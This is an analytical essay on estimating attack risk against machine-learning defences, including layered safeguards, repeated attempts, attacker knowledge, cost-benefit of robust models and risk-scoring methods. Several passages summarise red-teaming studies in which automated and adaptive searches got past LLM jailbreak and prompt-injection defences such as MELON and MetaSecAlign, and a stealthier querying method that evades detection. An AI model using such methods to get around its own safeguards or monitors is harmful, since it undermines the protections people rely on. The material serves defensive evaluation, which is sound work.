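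Suppose a company tests two scanners on the same 100 malicious files, and one misses 20 while the other misses 30. Multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate of six files that get past both. But with the same miss rates, the actual number could be 20, if the second scanner misses every file the first one misses, or zero, if they miss entirely different files.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input:

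$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \quad \text{with } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)} \text{ for each layer } i.$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Multiplying the two rates is correct only when ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5, about 15 of the 100 files in the example get past both scanners instead of six.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how far off such estimates can be. They put safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023, and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. For each request, an automated search combined ready-made sentences into a prompt, kept the most promising combinations and adapted them to the safeguards. The table shows the results for six safeguards, including a filter for unusual text and an instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The product in the last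 row is calculated from the safeguards' separate rates.

| Measure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Most effective of the six safeguards on its own | 65% |
| All six together, attacked as one system | 57% |
| Requests that got past every safeguard in separate attacks | 47% |
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |

The product is far too low, partly because each separate rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts those refusals six times. The 47% estimate avoids this error but is still too low. Randomness in the search may explain part of the gap. The search can fail on a request in one run and succeed in another, and a request counted towards the 47% only if six separate searches all succeeded.

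The safeguards tended to fail together mainly because some requests were easier than others. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards. Defences at different stages of an intrusion could also fail together. An employee who opens suspicious attachments may also put off installing patches, and a skilled attacker is likely to do better at every stage.

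A seventh safeguard, a classifier that judges prompts and answers, reduced the success rate to 3% on its own. All seven together reduced it to 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful, so the classifier provided nearly all of the protection. It was less effective against another attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts and the success rate was 19%.

These figures come from one old model and a test of forbidden answers, so they provide little evidence about the size of the error in a mail system. Dependence can also help the defender. For example, the changes that get a PDF past a hardened filter might damage the exploit inside it, in which case the 0.3 for the next stage would be too high.

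### Repeated attempts and exposure

An attacker whose first message fails can usually send another. Suppose each message passes the filter with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker, which ends the attack. Let *Q* be the probability that a message eventually passes. Either the current message passes, or it fails without exposing the attacker, who is then back at the start:

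$$Q = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,Q, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

If *d* is 0.1, the attacker eventually passes the original filter with probability 0.989 and the hardened one with probability 0.714. Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.2 for the later stages gives end-to-end success rates of 0.059 and 0.043. The hardening still reduces the filter's failure rate by 78%, but the attacker's end-to-end success rate by only 28%.

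The result depends heavily on the risk of exposure:

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Success with original filter | Success with hardened filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (only one attempt) | 0.054 | 0.012 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.020 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.043 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.058 | 4% |

When *d* is 0.1, hardening the filter increases the average number of messages the attacker sends from 1.1 to 3.6, which raises the probability of exposure at the filter from 1% to 29%. If nobody acts on the failed messages, the harder filter only delays the attacker. A company that hardens its filter should therefore also investigate what the filter blocks.

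#### The assumptions behind the formula

The calculation assumes that:

- every message has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to earlier ones;
- every failure carries the same risk of exposure, and an exposed attacker cannot start again;
- the attacker stops after the first message that passes, so the later stages get only one chance;
- the later probabilities do not depend on the filter or on the number of messages sent.

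All of these assumptions can be false. A failure rate of 0.2 might mean that each message has a 20% chance of passing, or that 20% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have one that never does. In the second case, repeating the same method achieves nothing, so the end-to-end rate with the hardened filter stays at 0.012. The all-or-nothing results on commercial cars looked more like the second case. An attacker who learns from failures gains more from repeated attempts, because *p* rises each time.

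The result also depends on which stages the attacker can repeat. If a failure at any stage sends the attacker back to the beginning, with the same 10% risk of exposure, the success rates are 0.36 with the original filter and 0.11 with the hardened one. Hardening then reduces the attacker's success by 70%, but this persistent attacker still does better against the hardened filter than an attacker with a single attempt does against the original.

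#### How many failures an attack needs

Attackers who refine an input by querying the target can run up many failures. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that researchers usually count all of an attack's queries equally, although a query that a security system flags costs the attacker much more than one it accepts. They propose

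$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one, such as a suspended account.

In tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, a query counted as flagged if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. RayS, one of the most efficient attacks, needed a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged. If each flagged query had a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, all 244 would go unnoticed only about 9% of the time.

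Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. An ordinary attack finds the boundary between "harmless" and "bad" by repeatedly halving the remaining distance, so about half of its queries land on the bad side. A stealthier attack can approach from the harmless side in small steps and stop at the first flag. This reduced RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but increased the number of harmless ones. With that reduction, an attacker in the example would stay unnoticed between 31% and 37% of the time.

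*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives the example of the social network X, where an account can post up to 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after roughly 5 to 10 violations. With a limit of 10 violations, an attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts if half were flagged. Suspension ends the attack only if the attacker can't get another account. For a spammer with thousands of accounts, each suspension is just an expense, so *d* is much lower than the suspension rate suggests.

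### How earlier stages change the attacker's knowledge

A tester has to decide how much the attacker knows, and in a staged attack the answer can depend on an earlier stage. An intruder who has stolen a copy of the filter can attack it with white-box methods, while others have to work without it. Let *t* be the probability that the attacker has stolen the model, and let *s*_white and *s*_black be the success rates with and without it. The overall success rate against the filter is

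$$s = t \cdot s_{\text{white}} + (1-t) \cdot s_{\text{black}}.$$

Suppose the attack's success rate is 1 with the model and 0.33 without it, as in the study that Raff and colleagues cite on white-box and grey-box attacks. If the attacker has a 5% chance of having stolen the model, *s* is about 0.36. If the chance is 60%, *s* is about 0.73. With the later stages from the mail example, the end-to-end rates are 0.022 and 0.044. Better protection of the stored model could therefore halve the attacker's success without changing the filter's robustness.

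Theft also makes the risk of exposure from failed messages matter much less, because an attacker with a copy can test files in private.

The right value of *t* depends on the attacker's objective. An intruder who has already reached a company's file server doesn't need to deceive its mail filter. But someone who breaks into the mail provider could use the stolen filter to attack all the provider's customers. If the provider has published the model, *t* is 1.

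#### Knowledge between black-box and white-box

The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, although an intruder may find only a document that names the model's architecture. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested how much partial knowledge helps. They trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the architecture, the source of the training pictures (Bing or Google) and the balance between the two classes. They then created adversarial examples on one classifier and tried them on others, in almost 13,000 tests.

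The attacks worked much better when both classifiers had the same architecture. Simple changes, such as blurring or covering part of a picture, did better than optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. Knowing the architecture may therefore be very useful to an attacker who wants to use optimised methods. A tester can account for this by adding a term to the formula for each level of attacker knowledge, weighted by the probability of that level.

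Alecci and colleagues also found it easier to disguise members of the rarer class as members of the common one than the reverse. If this applies to mail, it favours attackers, because malicious files are usually much rarer than harmless ones. It may not apply, because the experiments used photographs, and a malicious file must still work after the attacker alters it.

Knowing how a defence works makes less difference when attacks already work well without that knowledge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs a language model twice, once with the user's request and once with instructions only to summarise the material. If the model uses the same tools both times, MELON concludes that the material contains an injected instruction. An automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without being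 told how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. If the attacker's chance of learning how MELON works increased from 5% to 60%, their overall success rate would therefore rise only from 77% to 87%.

The formula can overstate how much theft helps if the people who can steal a model are also better attackers in other ways, since they would then succeed more often than average even without it. The average can also hide the risk from a single very capable intruder, so a company that expects one should look at *s*_white separately.

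### How staging can raise the estimate

Adding stages to a model of an attack usually lowers the estimated success rate, because each stage multiplies the estimate by a number below 1. But a staged assessment also has to consider everything the attacker can do at each stage, which can raise the estimate.

Attackers can ignore the perturbation budget and write a completely new file. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes an experiment by Nassi and colleagues in which projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made a self-driving vehicle stop or leave its lane. The researchers created a fake sign instead of slightly changing a real one. Robust accuracy puts no upper limit on how often such attacks succeed.

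An attacker with months to prepare may also shift the model by gradual poisoning before sending the malicious file. A test of today's model then doesn't measure the robustness of the model that will receive the file. If the poisoning succeeds half the time and raises *p*, the chance of passing the hardened filter, from 0.2 to 0.8, the average chance of passing is 0.5, and the end-to-end rate for a single message is 0.03 instead of 0.012.

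Finally, attackers can choose the weakest component. Suppose a mail service has separate classifiers for PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives, and an attacker can evade them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The average is 0.27, but an attacker who knows the weak point sends a ZIP archive and succeeds 60% of the time. Hardening the PDF classifier further would not lower that rate.

The same applies to routes that avoid the model. In the mail example with repeated attempts, suppose the attacker also tries a stolen password that has an independent 4% chance of leading to the files. The total chance of theft is then 9.7% with the original filter and 8.1% with the hardened one, a relative reduction of only 16%.

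### The case for worst-case testing

Even if hardening a filter matters little to some attackers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testers should search for its worst possible errors, whatever the purpose of the test. They recommend assuming an extremely thorough attacker who takes as long as necessary to develop the best attack.

Worst-case testing is useful for assessing reliability even when nobody plans to attack. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A tester who deliberately searches for failures may find one, and if a determined search finds nothing, accidental failures are less likely too.

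They also argue that defenders should not rely on attackers' ignorance. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a key is public. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true. A white-box result is still valid even if the company's estimate of *t* is far too low.

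Carlini and colleagues accept that a limit on the size of alterations does not match real threats well, but they consider it almost certain that a model that fails within such a limit would also fail under more realistic conditions. A clear limit also lets other researchers check a claim, because they know what would disprove it.

#### Evidence from adaptive attacks

The 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gives the best recent evidence for testing with strong attacks. They examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Many researchers had tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most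 of the 12.

One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model still follows it. Known attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. Its reported attack success rate of 2% rose to 96% under adaptive attack. Of four detectors for malicious text, attackers got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

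In a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in an online competition collectively found a successful attack every time.

An error in any stage's success rate carries through to the end-to-end estimate, however carefully the later stages are assessed. In the mail example, a company that used the 1% rate from a list of known attacks would estimate an end-to-end success rate of 0.0006 for one message. With the 95% rate from adaptive attacks, the estimate would be 0.057, which is 95 times as high.

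### The reply

A worst-case result within a budget is not the worst case for the system. An attacker can cause more harm than the test shows by exceeding the budget, and an error that the test counts as a failure may not help the attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* adds that a benchmark fixes what the attacker can do, while real attackers change their methods. It recommends judging a system by how much effort an attack requires, and looking for defences that require far more effort from the attacker than from the defender.

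Failure within a small budget is also weaker evidence of failure in realistic conditions for a system than for a model. In the simulated driving tests, detectors missed altered stop signs, but the car still stopped because it had detected the signs earlier. In network intrusion detection, the altered features that fool a detector may not match any traffic that could still carry out the attack.

The 2025 results do not give the probability that an ordinary attacker succeeds either. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and said they wanted to learn whether a defence worked, not how hard it was to break. In the detector tests, the search received a confidence score after each attempt, which few outsiders would see. The 100% figure for people also means that at least one of many participants succeeded, not that each did. This is the right measure for a public service attacked by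 thousands of people who share methods, but it overstates the risk from a single attacker with one attempt.

Carlini and colleagues say that the reason for a test should determine its design. They contrast a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model with a car's vision system that has to work in the worst case. Their strongest point against purely goal-based testing is that a tester who assumes a weak attacker will get a reassuring result. The solution is to limit the attacker's access and resources only where evidence supports the limit, and then to look for the strongest attack within those limits at every stage.

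The different tests then answer different questions:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of known attacks | Does the defence stop attacks that people have already published? |
| Robust accuracy | How many inputs survive the strongest available attack within the budget? |
| Adaptive attack on one defence | Can a capable attacker who studies this defence get past it? |
| Adaptive attack on the assembled system | How often does the attacker reach the model-level goal with every layer in place? |
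| Staged test against an objective | How often does an attacker with stated means get what they want, and what stops them? |

A model developer who doesn't know where customers will use a classifier can measure only its robust accuracy and resistance to adaptive attacks. A company that runs the classifier in a mail service can do the rest of the assessment, and should do so before deciding whether low robust accuracy is harmless or urgent.

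### What a report of a staged test should state

Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for evidence that links the attacker's action to a failed objective, along with the conditions under which the attack works and those under which it stops working. Carlini and colleagues ask for the exact threat model and the settings of each attack, and recommend repeating the test with parts of the defence removed. Debenedetti and colleagues want both the total number of queries and the number flagged. For a staged test, these requirements suggest that a report should state:

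- the attacker's objective, and what the tester counted as reaching it;
- the attacker's starting access, knowledge and resources, with the evidence for any limit on them;
- how many attempts reached each stage and how many got through it;
- how many times the attacker could try, how many attempts were flagged and what the defenders did in response;
- how the tester adapted the attack, and what feedback the attacker received;
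- separate results for attackers with and without a copy of the model, before any averaging;
- how the results change when the tester removes each layer;
- which routes to the objective the tester left out.

Counts are more useful than percentages from separate experiments because they preserve the dependence between stages. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 altered PDFs through the hardened filter and 200 pass. The tester opens those 200 files on computers set up like the company's, and the exploit runs on 60. The tester then gets files out of 12 of those 60 computers. If files that evade the filter are more likely to contain a broken exploit, the count of 60 already includes that effect.

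The end-to-end rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 2.1% if the attempts are independent. A test with only 100 PDFs would have had a 30% chance of recording no theft. A tester who can't run thousands of complete attempts can start some tests at a later stage, for example by running the exploit on a company computer with permission. The resulting rates are valid for the whole attack only if the starting point resembles the position a real attacker would have reached. Starting on an administrator's computer with every security warning switched off would make the last stage look much easier than it is.

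## When a more robust model is worth its cost

A more robust model usually costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It is worth having only if the attacks it stops would have cost more than the extra training and mistakes. Raff and colleagues express this comparison as a formula and use it to argue that most companies should not build robust models. Whether the formula supports this advice depends mainly on how often attackers try and how much a successful attack costs the company.

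### The break-even calculation

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A* on normal inputs, and a share *p* of all its inputs are attacks. A robust alternative has a lower accuracy, *A* − *z*. A mistake on a normal input costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. In the formula, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets normal inputs wrong. Leaving training aside, the two models cost the same when

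$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z).$$

Moving the attack terms to one side and the ordinary mistakes to the other gives

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z.$$

The left side is the saving from attacks that the robust model stops, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{p\,c_a A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a p}.$$

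If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes *z* = *Ap*. For example, suppose a mail filter that is 95% accurate on normal messages receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. It misclassifies 495 of the 9,900 normal messages and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust filter that is 94.05% accurate across all 10,000 messages also makes 595 errors. The company should therefore accept a loss in accuracy of at most 0.95 percentage points.

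If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the allowed loss of accuracy rises to about 48 points. No company would run a filter that gets more than half its mail wrong, so any realistic loss would be below this limit and therefore acceptable.

Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because the saving *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) grows with *A*.

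Robust models also cost more to train. According to the same paper, an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train, and robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose a company spends an extra $100,000 to train a robust filter that will process ten million messages, or one cent per message. If the filter loses 0.5 points of accuracy and the other figures stay the same, each error must cost at least $0.01 / (0.0095 − 0.005) = $2.22 for the filter to pay for itself. If it loses more than 0.95 points, it isn't worth using even if training is free.

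### How the attack share and cost ratio change the answer

The table shows the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
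| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 87 |

The advice against robust models fits the upper left of the table. It depends on the belief that attacks are rare for most companies, since the formula favours robustness wherever attacks are common or expensive. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a bank loan. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, voluntarily or by court order, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. The fraud can then cost the bank orders of magnitude more than the mistake, which can make a robust model worthwhile.

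A company can also use the formula to calculate how common attacks must be to justify a more robust model. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%. If a successful attack cost the same as an ordinary mistake, this drop in accuracy would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of files were attacks. If an attack cost 100 times as much, one in about 4,850 files would be enough. The true threshold is higher, because adversarial training did not stop attackers who changed more bytes.

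### What the formula assumes about attacks

Both assumptions about attack success favour the robust model. An attack on an ordinary model can fail, and an attacker who adapts to a robust model may succeed far more often than its ordinary error rate suggests. If robustness looks too expensive even under these assumptions, the case against it is strong. If it looks worthwhile, the company should repeat the calculation with measured rates. Let *s*_ord and *s*_rob be the attack success rates against the ordinary and robust models. The largest acceptable loss is then

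$$z = \frac{p\,c_a\,(s_{\text{ord}} - s_{\text{rob}})}{c_n(1-p)}.$$

When the two success rates are equal, no loss of accuracy is justified, however much an attack costs. Adaptive attacks have got past many defences that at first looked strong, so a company should measure *s*_rob with attacks designed for the robust model.

A successful attack on the model also has a different cost from a theft, because many files that pass a filter do no harm. In the previous section's mail filter example, hardening lowers the end-to-end success rate of one altered PDF from 0.054 to 0.012. Suppose the company receives a million messages a year, two of them carrying altered PDFs from separate attackers. A theft costs $500,000 and an ordinary mistake costs $5.

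Hardening the model saves 2 × 0.042 × $500,000 = $42,000 a year. This covers the cost of 8,400 extra mistakes, or a drop in accuracy of 0.84 percentage points. If each attacker can keep trying, with a 10% risk of being exposed after every failure, the saving falls to about $16,500 and the acceptable drop in accuracy to 0.33 points.

The company could instead install patches faster, so that the exploit runs 3% of the time rather than 30%. That would save $48,600 a year if each attacker had one attempt and about $53,000 if they could keep trying, with no loss of accuracy.

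### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues recommend several ways to reduce the risk without a robust model, mostly by making attacks less likely.

After someone labels a training example, the company adds a digital signature to the example and its label together. If an intruder later changes either, the signature no longer matches. The attacker then has to influence new data before the company signs it, for example by getting a job as a labeller. Having several people label each example makes this harder, and the company can return to an earlier version of the data if it discovers poisoning.

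Signatures protect a filter less well if it learns from incoming mail, because the attacker writes some of the data before anyone signs it. A person can review new data and model updates before the filter uses them. Raff and colleagues consider this review much cheaper than a public scandal like the one over Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

A service can restrict access to a model by requiring a credit card or a hardware key. This works if getting past the requirement is harder or riskier than attacking the model directly. A company cannot demand a credit card from everyone who sends it mail, but a mail provider could ask for one when someone opens an account, which would make it more expensive for attackers to test malicious files. Hand-written rules can also limit which inputs the model decides on.

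Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining can shorten the useful life of an attack. But retraining that rarely does little to hinder an attacker who can prepare a new file within a day.

A company can keep its original training data offline and work with a copy that contains hidden marks. If someone steals the copy, the marks may help identify who is using it. To hide individual records, the company can merge rare categories into an "other" category before applying differential privacy, although this may make the model less useful.

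**Audits.** Checking random predictions by hand limits how large *p* could plausibly be. As calculated earlier, finding no evasion in 1,000 messages that a filter passed suggests a share below 0.3%. For a filter with 95% accuracy, the most accuracy worth giving up for a robust model would then be just under 0.3 points if an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, but 22 points if it does 100 times as much. A small audit can rule out a robust model only when attacks do fairly little harm. Lowering the limit on *p* to 0.01% would take about 30,000 messages with no evasions.

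Companies can also look for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their apparent needs. For example, someone who seems to live in France might query a translation service in many language pairs, none of which include French. This could indicate model theft, but the customer could also be a translator.

These measures add work for staff and inconvenience for users. Raff and colleagues do not quantify either drawback or how much each measure reduces attacks. A company should compare these drawbacks with the accuracy it would lose by using a robust model.

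### When a robust model is the better choice

Raff and colleagues favour robust models in two situations, both of which can give the attacker white-box knowledge. In the first, an intruder has stolen the model or its training data. In the second, a company must install the model on customers' computers, as with the Cylance antivirus product, and a motivated attacker can take it apart.

Query limits and account checks do not help much in either situation. After a theft, a company may regain some secrecy by replacing the model with one that differs enough from the stolen copy. A company that sells its model as part of a product does not have this option, because attackers can obtain each new version as easily as customers can.

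The paper also recommends that three kinds of organisation assess their models and make the riskiest ones more robust: those that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks; suppliers of models that other companies build into their products; and governments and their suppliers. An attack on a supplier's model can affect all its customers, so giving up some accuracy for robustness may be worthwhile for the supplier even if it would not be for any single customer.

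Robustness may also have smaller drawbacks if designers use what they know about the task. Non-negative networks, a malware defence that Raff and colleagues cite, prevent harmless features from lowering a file's malware score, so an attacker can no longer disguise a malicious file by adding text from trusted programs. The defence only has to withstand one change that attackers find easy to make, rather than every small change to an input.

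### A severity score and an attack graph

The break-even formula treats all attacks on a model alike, but a company also has to decide which ones to deal with first. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) developed a severity score for types of attack and a way to include those attacks in an attack graph.

The severity score has four parts: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack in a particular deployment, its impact and its performance. Eight experts compared pairs of items within each part. For example, they judged whether data similar to the training set was harder to obtain than control over a sensor, and by how much. The researchers converted the answers into weights and asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent. An attack's score is the weighted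 average of the items that apply to it.

The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.6 count as strong. They considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain. The attacks rated most severe were two kinds of black-box evasion and extraction through queries, because these require little from the attacker. Poisoning scored low because the attacker has to change the training data. These results reflect the opinions of eight experts in 2021 and don't measure how often the attacks work.

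To place attacks in a network, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs. The risk of reaching a point *a* in the graph is

$$\text{Risk}(a) = \text{impact}(a) \times \text{likelihood}(a).$$

If an attacker must complete several steps, the method multiplies the likelihoods of those steps. If any one of several steps is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. The researchers compared two routes to misleading a model in a small example network.

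| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Pose as a customer and query the model | Take over the web server, break into the database and alter the training data |
| Likelihood | 0.6 | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.1 |

They conclude that the company should deal with the evasion route first. Poisoning would do more damage, but it depends on two ordinary software flaws as well as a successful attack on the model. Patching the web server would close the poisoning route without changing the model.

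The ranking is uncertain because the likelihoods are standard values for low, medium and high difficulty rather than measured rates, and because multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent. The paper also gives two different values for an attack with low performance: 0.71 in the formula and 0.35 in the example. The lower value makes more sense, but using 0.71 would give the poisoning route a risk of 0.2 as well. Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on this network but did not compare its results with real attacks.

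### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a more automated scoring method that people without expertise in attacks on models can use. A language model adapts 33 questions to the system being assessed. The questions cover the system's design, its safeguards and the damage that different failures would cause. Someone who knows the system answers them for one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee.

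FRAME then scores a list of attacks in four steps:

1. Feasibility. It multiplies the scores of the conditions an attack needs, such as feedback from the model or access to training data. It takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
2. Success rate. It looks up results for similar attacks and systems in published studies. If there is no exact match, it uses less similar cases and gives them less weight.
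3. Impact. It combines the owner's ratings of the damage the attack could do.
4. Final score. It multiplies the three values by 10 and limits the result to 10.

If an attack could be digital or physical, FRAME calculates a likelihood for each version and combines the two likelihoods. It also removes attacks that the system's design rules out. For example, an attack that needs confidence scores gets 0 if the model never reveals them.

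The paper's formula for the third step contradicts its text. According to the text, the impact value rises with the number and severity of possible harms, but the formula multiplies terms of the form 1 − severity, so the value falls. Subtracting the product from 1 would fit the text, but the paper does not give this version.

The published success rates also vary in relevance and accuracy. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset and cybersecurity for 21%. A language model extracted the results, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

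#### How well the scores matched people's judgement

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were using, including a malware classifier for e-mail. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questions and then said whether they agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts in attacks on models discussed the results and together gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

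For a model that ranks product reviews, two kinds of evasion scored 5.98 and 5.59, while the next three attacks scored between 2.68 and 2.85. The owners agreed that manipulated reviews were the main danger, because they expected users or administrators to notice delays quickly. Privacy attacks ranked unusually high for the e-mail classifier because of legal requirements and the sensitive content of messages.

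These ratings are evidence that the rankings seem sensible to people who know the systems. However, all the raters saw FRAME's answers first, which may have influenced their opinions. A harder test would be to have experts rank the attacks before seeing the scores, or to compare the scores with the results of actual attacks on the systems.

#### One score for the mail filter

Suppose an outsider sends altered PDFs and can see only whether they arrive. FRAME links this attack to the system's features, its input checks and the feedback it gives. If each scores 0.5 and sending a file scores 1, the product is 0.125. Suppose the products for all attacks on the filter range from 0.001 to 0.5. The rescaled feasibility is then about 0.78. With a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.8, the score is

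$$10 \times 0.78 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 5.6.$$

If the company hardens the filter so that only 20% of attempts succeed, replacing 0.9 with 0.2 reduces the score by 78%, to 1.2. This matches the reduction in theft when each attacker has one attempt. But if attackers can keep trying at a 10% risk of exposure, hardening reduces theft by only 28%. FRAME's questions do not cover repeated attempts. The three experts suggested adding one about the number of queries, because monitoring systems may detect attacks that need many. The questions also omit whether the recipient's PDF reader is patched, although an owner could consider this when rating the impact. An attack graph could include the patch as a separate condition.

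To update a score after adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply it by the new success rate, even though the score already includes the original rate. In the review example, a new rate of 30% lowers the highest evasion score from 5.98 to 1.80, below the delay and extraction attacks. If the original rate was 60%, the score should only halve, to 2.99, and evasion would still rank first. With the published method, a defence that left the success rate at 60% would appear to reduce the risk by 40%.

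A new safeguard that made every attack ten times less feasible would lower all the logarithms by the same amount, so the scores would hardly change after rescaling. A company can therefore use FRAME to rank attacks on one system, but it cannot tell from a score of 5.6 whether a defence is worth $50,000.

### Estimating how often attackers will try

Both scoring systems estimate how easily an attack could succeed and how much damage it would do, but not how many attackers will try it. The break-even formula needs that number, and it is the hardest input to estimate because attackers respond to the defence.

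Some attackers will switch routes when a model becomes more robust. In the mail example, hardening the filter against two attackers with one attempt each saves $42,000 a year. If an attacker whose PDF is blocked then tries a stolen password, which has a 4% chance of leading to the files, the total chance of theft per attacker is 0.058 with the original filter and 0.044 with the hardened one. The saving then falls to $14,000 a year, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.28 points. An audit of the filter would show fewer evasions but would not include the thefts that now happen through passwords.

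Attackers may also start to target a model they used to ignore, for example once better security elsewhere has made the model the easiest route. A low attack rate today can therefore be a poor predictor of next year's rate. If someone published a convenient tool for evading a filter and the attack share rose from 0.01% to 1%, the acceptable loss would rise from 0.94 to 48 points at a cost ratio of 100.

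The owner of a robust model can make the opposite mistake by seeing few attacks and replacing it with a more accurate but weaker model. Attacks may be rare because attackers have given up on the robust model, and the replacement could bring them back. The decision depends on how many attacks the weaker model would attract, which can't be learned from the robust model's past records.

A company can still decide without a precise forecast. It can calculate the attack share above which the robust model is the better choice and check whether all plausible estimates fall on the same side. If they do not, the company can develop a robust model in advance and deploy it when attacks increase. Waiting to deploy it works for gradual changes, such as a rise in spam that an audit would reveal. It works less well against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because the company may not notice the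 higher attack rate until after the theft.
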